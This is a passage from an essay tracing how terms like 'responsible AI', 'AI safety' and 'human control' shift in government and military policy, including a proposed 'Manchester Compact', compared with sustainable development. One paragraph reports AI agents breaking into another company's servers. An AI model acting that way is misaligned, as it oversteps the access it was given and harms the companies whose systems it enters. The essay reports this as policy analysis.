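The term "responsible AI" is still used, but it has lost more of its content. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise not to develop AI for weapons, though the revised principles still have a heading about responsible development. Kyle called the British institute's turn to security "the logical next step" in responsible AI development, although the same announcement dropped bias, which had been one of responsible AI's main concerns since the first lists of principles.

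The American military made the most open change in meaning, to the term "responsible AI". In 2020 the Department of Defense listed "responsible" and "equitable" among its principles for AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section "clarifying" responsible AI. It directs the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. An officer could therefore have called it responsible to refuse a system in 2020 and to accept the same system in 2026.

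The summits on responsible military AI are less clear evidence of emptying. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, compared with about 60 at the second. The United States and China were not among the 35. If "responsible" had become an empty word, governments should have had no trouble signing. Some probably feared that even a non-binding text would put them at a disadvantage against rivals who ignored it. But the Trump administration has rejected many international texts whatever they contained, so its refusal is weak evidence about this one.

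Company teams are weak evidence too. Microsoft still has an Office of Responsible AI, for example, but outsiders can't easily find out how often such an office has delayed or stopped a product. A count of those decisions would be better evidence than the number of staff.

### "Human control" as a successor

Some governments no longer agree on "safety" but have begun to agree on "human control". China's account of Xi Jinping's talks with Trump in September 2026 used the phrase (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi repeated that AI should remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*,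 2026).

After that meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

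"Involved" can mean very little. If a system proposes 600 targets in a ten-hour shift and one officer has to approve them all, she has a minute for each, so she is involved in every decision but can hardly check any of them. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers fewer decisions, but it is much easier to tell whether a government has broken it.

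Two weeks after Shenzhen, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
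- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Human control is attractive as an umbrella term because it sounds modest. A government can want it whether it fears extinction, fears a rival's weapons, or dislikes the idea of foreign companies running its economy. But the term leaves out much of what "AI safety" covered in its broad sense. Humans are still in control of the AI when a chatbot helps a terrorist make a weapon at his request, when a police state uses AI to track dissidents, and when a bank's lending software discriminates as its managers intended.

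Burnham's fourth guardrail brings some of this back by mentioning bad actors and the public good, so the compact's scope has started to widen before anyone has negotiated it. "A force for good" is the vaguest phrase on the list, and almost any developer could claim to satisfy it.

The first guardrail has the opposite problem. The day before Burnham announced the compact, the British institute told him that there are no known methods for making a model consistently act as intended. If that is right, no advanced model can be relied on to do what people want, and the guardrail, taken literally, would keep all of them off the market. Governments are unlikely to accept that, so negotiators will probably have to specify how often a model may misbehave and how quickly someone must be able to stop it. Without those limits, every developer can say that its models do what people want.

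The guardrails on reporting and outside checks are easier to turn into rules. In the same announcement, Burnham's government promised a law requiring organisations that run essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It asks AI developers only to be "quick" in reporting incidents. A deadline in hours would make it possible to prove that a report was late, though some governments might then refuse to sign.

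The British institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other governments therefore have a reason to take the compact seriously, since Britain is not asking them to copy rules it has already written. But the G20 normally works by consensus and includes the United States, so Britain could wait a long time for a loosely worded agreement and still have no AI law.

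Burnham calls the proposal, his main one on AI as prime minister, a compact "on AI safety". Less than two years earlier, a previous British government had removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

### How AI differs from sustainable development

"Sustainable development" kept its name and gained supporters but missed most of its targets. "AI safety" may do the same, though four differences between the two make that less certain.

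A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, so a government can deal with them directly. Burnham spoke to the heads of two of them on a single Saturday and planned to speak to a third within days. Sustainable development depends on far more people, including everyone who fells trees, and no prime minister could speak to them all. Outsiders can also check AI promises company by company, as METR did after Seoul. But these companies have most of the expertise and all of the unreleased models, and the American centre can test those models only if the companies agree. A single government's refusal also matters more for AI. The SDGs survived an American rejection, but an AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

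AI safety has changed faster than sustainable development. The Brundtland commission's definition has lasted almost forty years, while the American institute has had three names in three years. The faster pace makes failure easier to see, because companies that promised frameworks at Seoul had nine months to publish them, whereas governments gave themselves 15 years to meet the SDGs. It also makes agreements go out of date. Every model may now pass a test that frightened officials in 2024, and it is hard to hold a body to its original promises when it changes its name every year or so.

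AI safety failures can be easier to notice than environmental damage. Soil erosion and species loss are gradual, and most people never notice when a target becomes unreachable, but AI agents that break into another company's servers make the news within days. Such reports preceded Trump's request in September for "tremendous self-policing" by AI companies under a voluntary safety pact, and they probably explain why even a government hostile to the word "safety" has returned to the subject. But public alarm doesn't guarantee a strong response. The administration has not said how it will monitor the pact, so a company could break it without anyone finding out.

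It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused an incident, whereas an oil spill leaves visible evidence. Burnham said that a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools, but investigators had not finished their work. On 13 November, after a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the United States, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether it might be related to AI. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," and then said he could not rule anything out.

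The technical core of AI safety can continue without the name, since engineers can keep testing models whatever their employer is called. The network's members agreed on a good deal about how to test them in the same month that they dropped the word "safety". Sustainable development also had a technical core, the foresters' and fishery managers' rules about harvesting, which remained useful while the wider term grew vague. In both fields, the hardest choice can't be settled by measurement. Foresters can calculate how many trees will grow back, but not how much forest a country should keep. Governments likewise have to decide what risk to accept, even when evaluators can estimate how often a model will help someone make a weapon. None of the network's ten members has published a limit.
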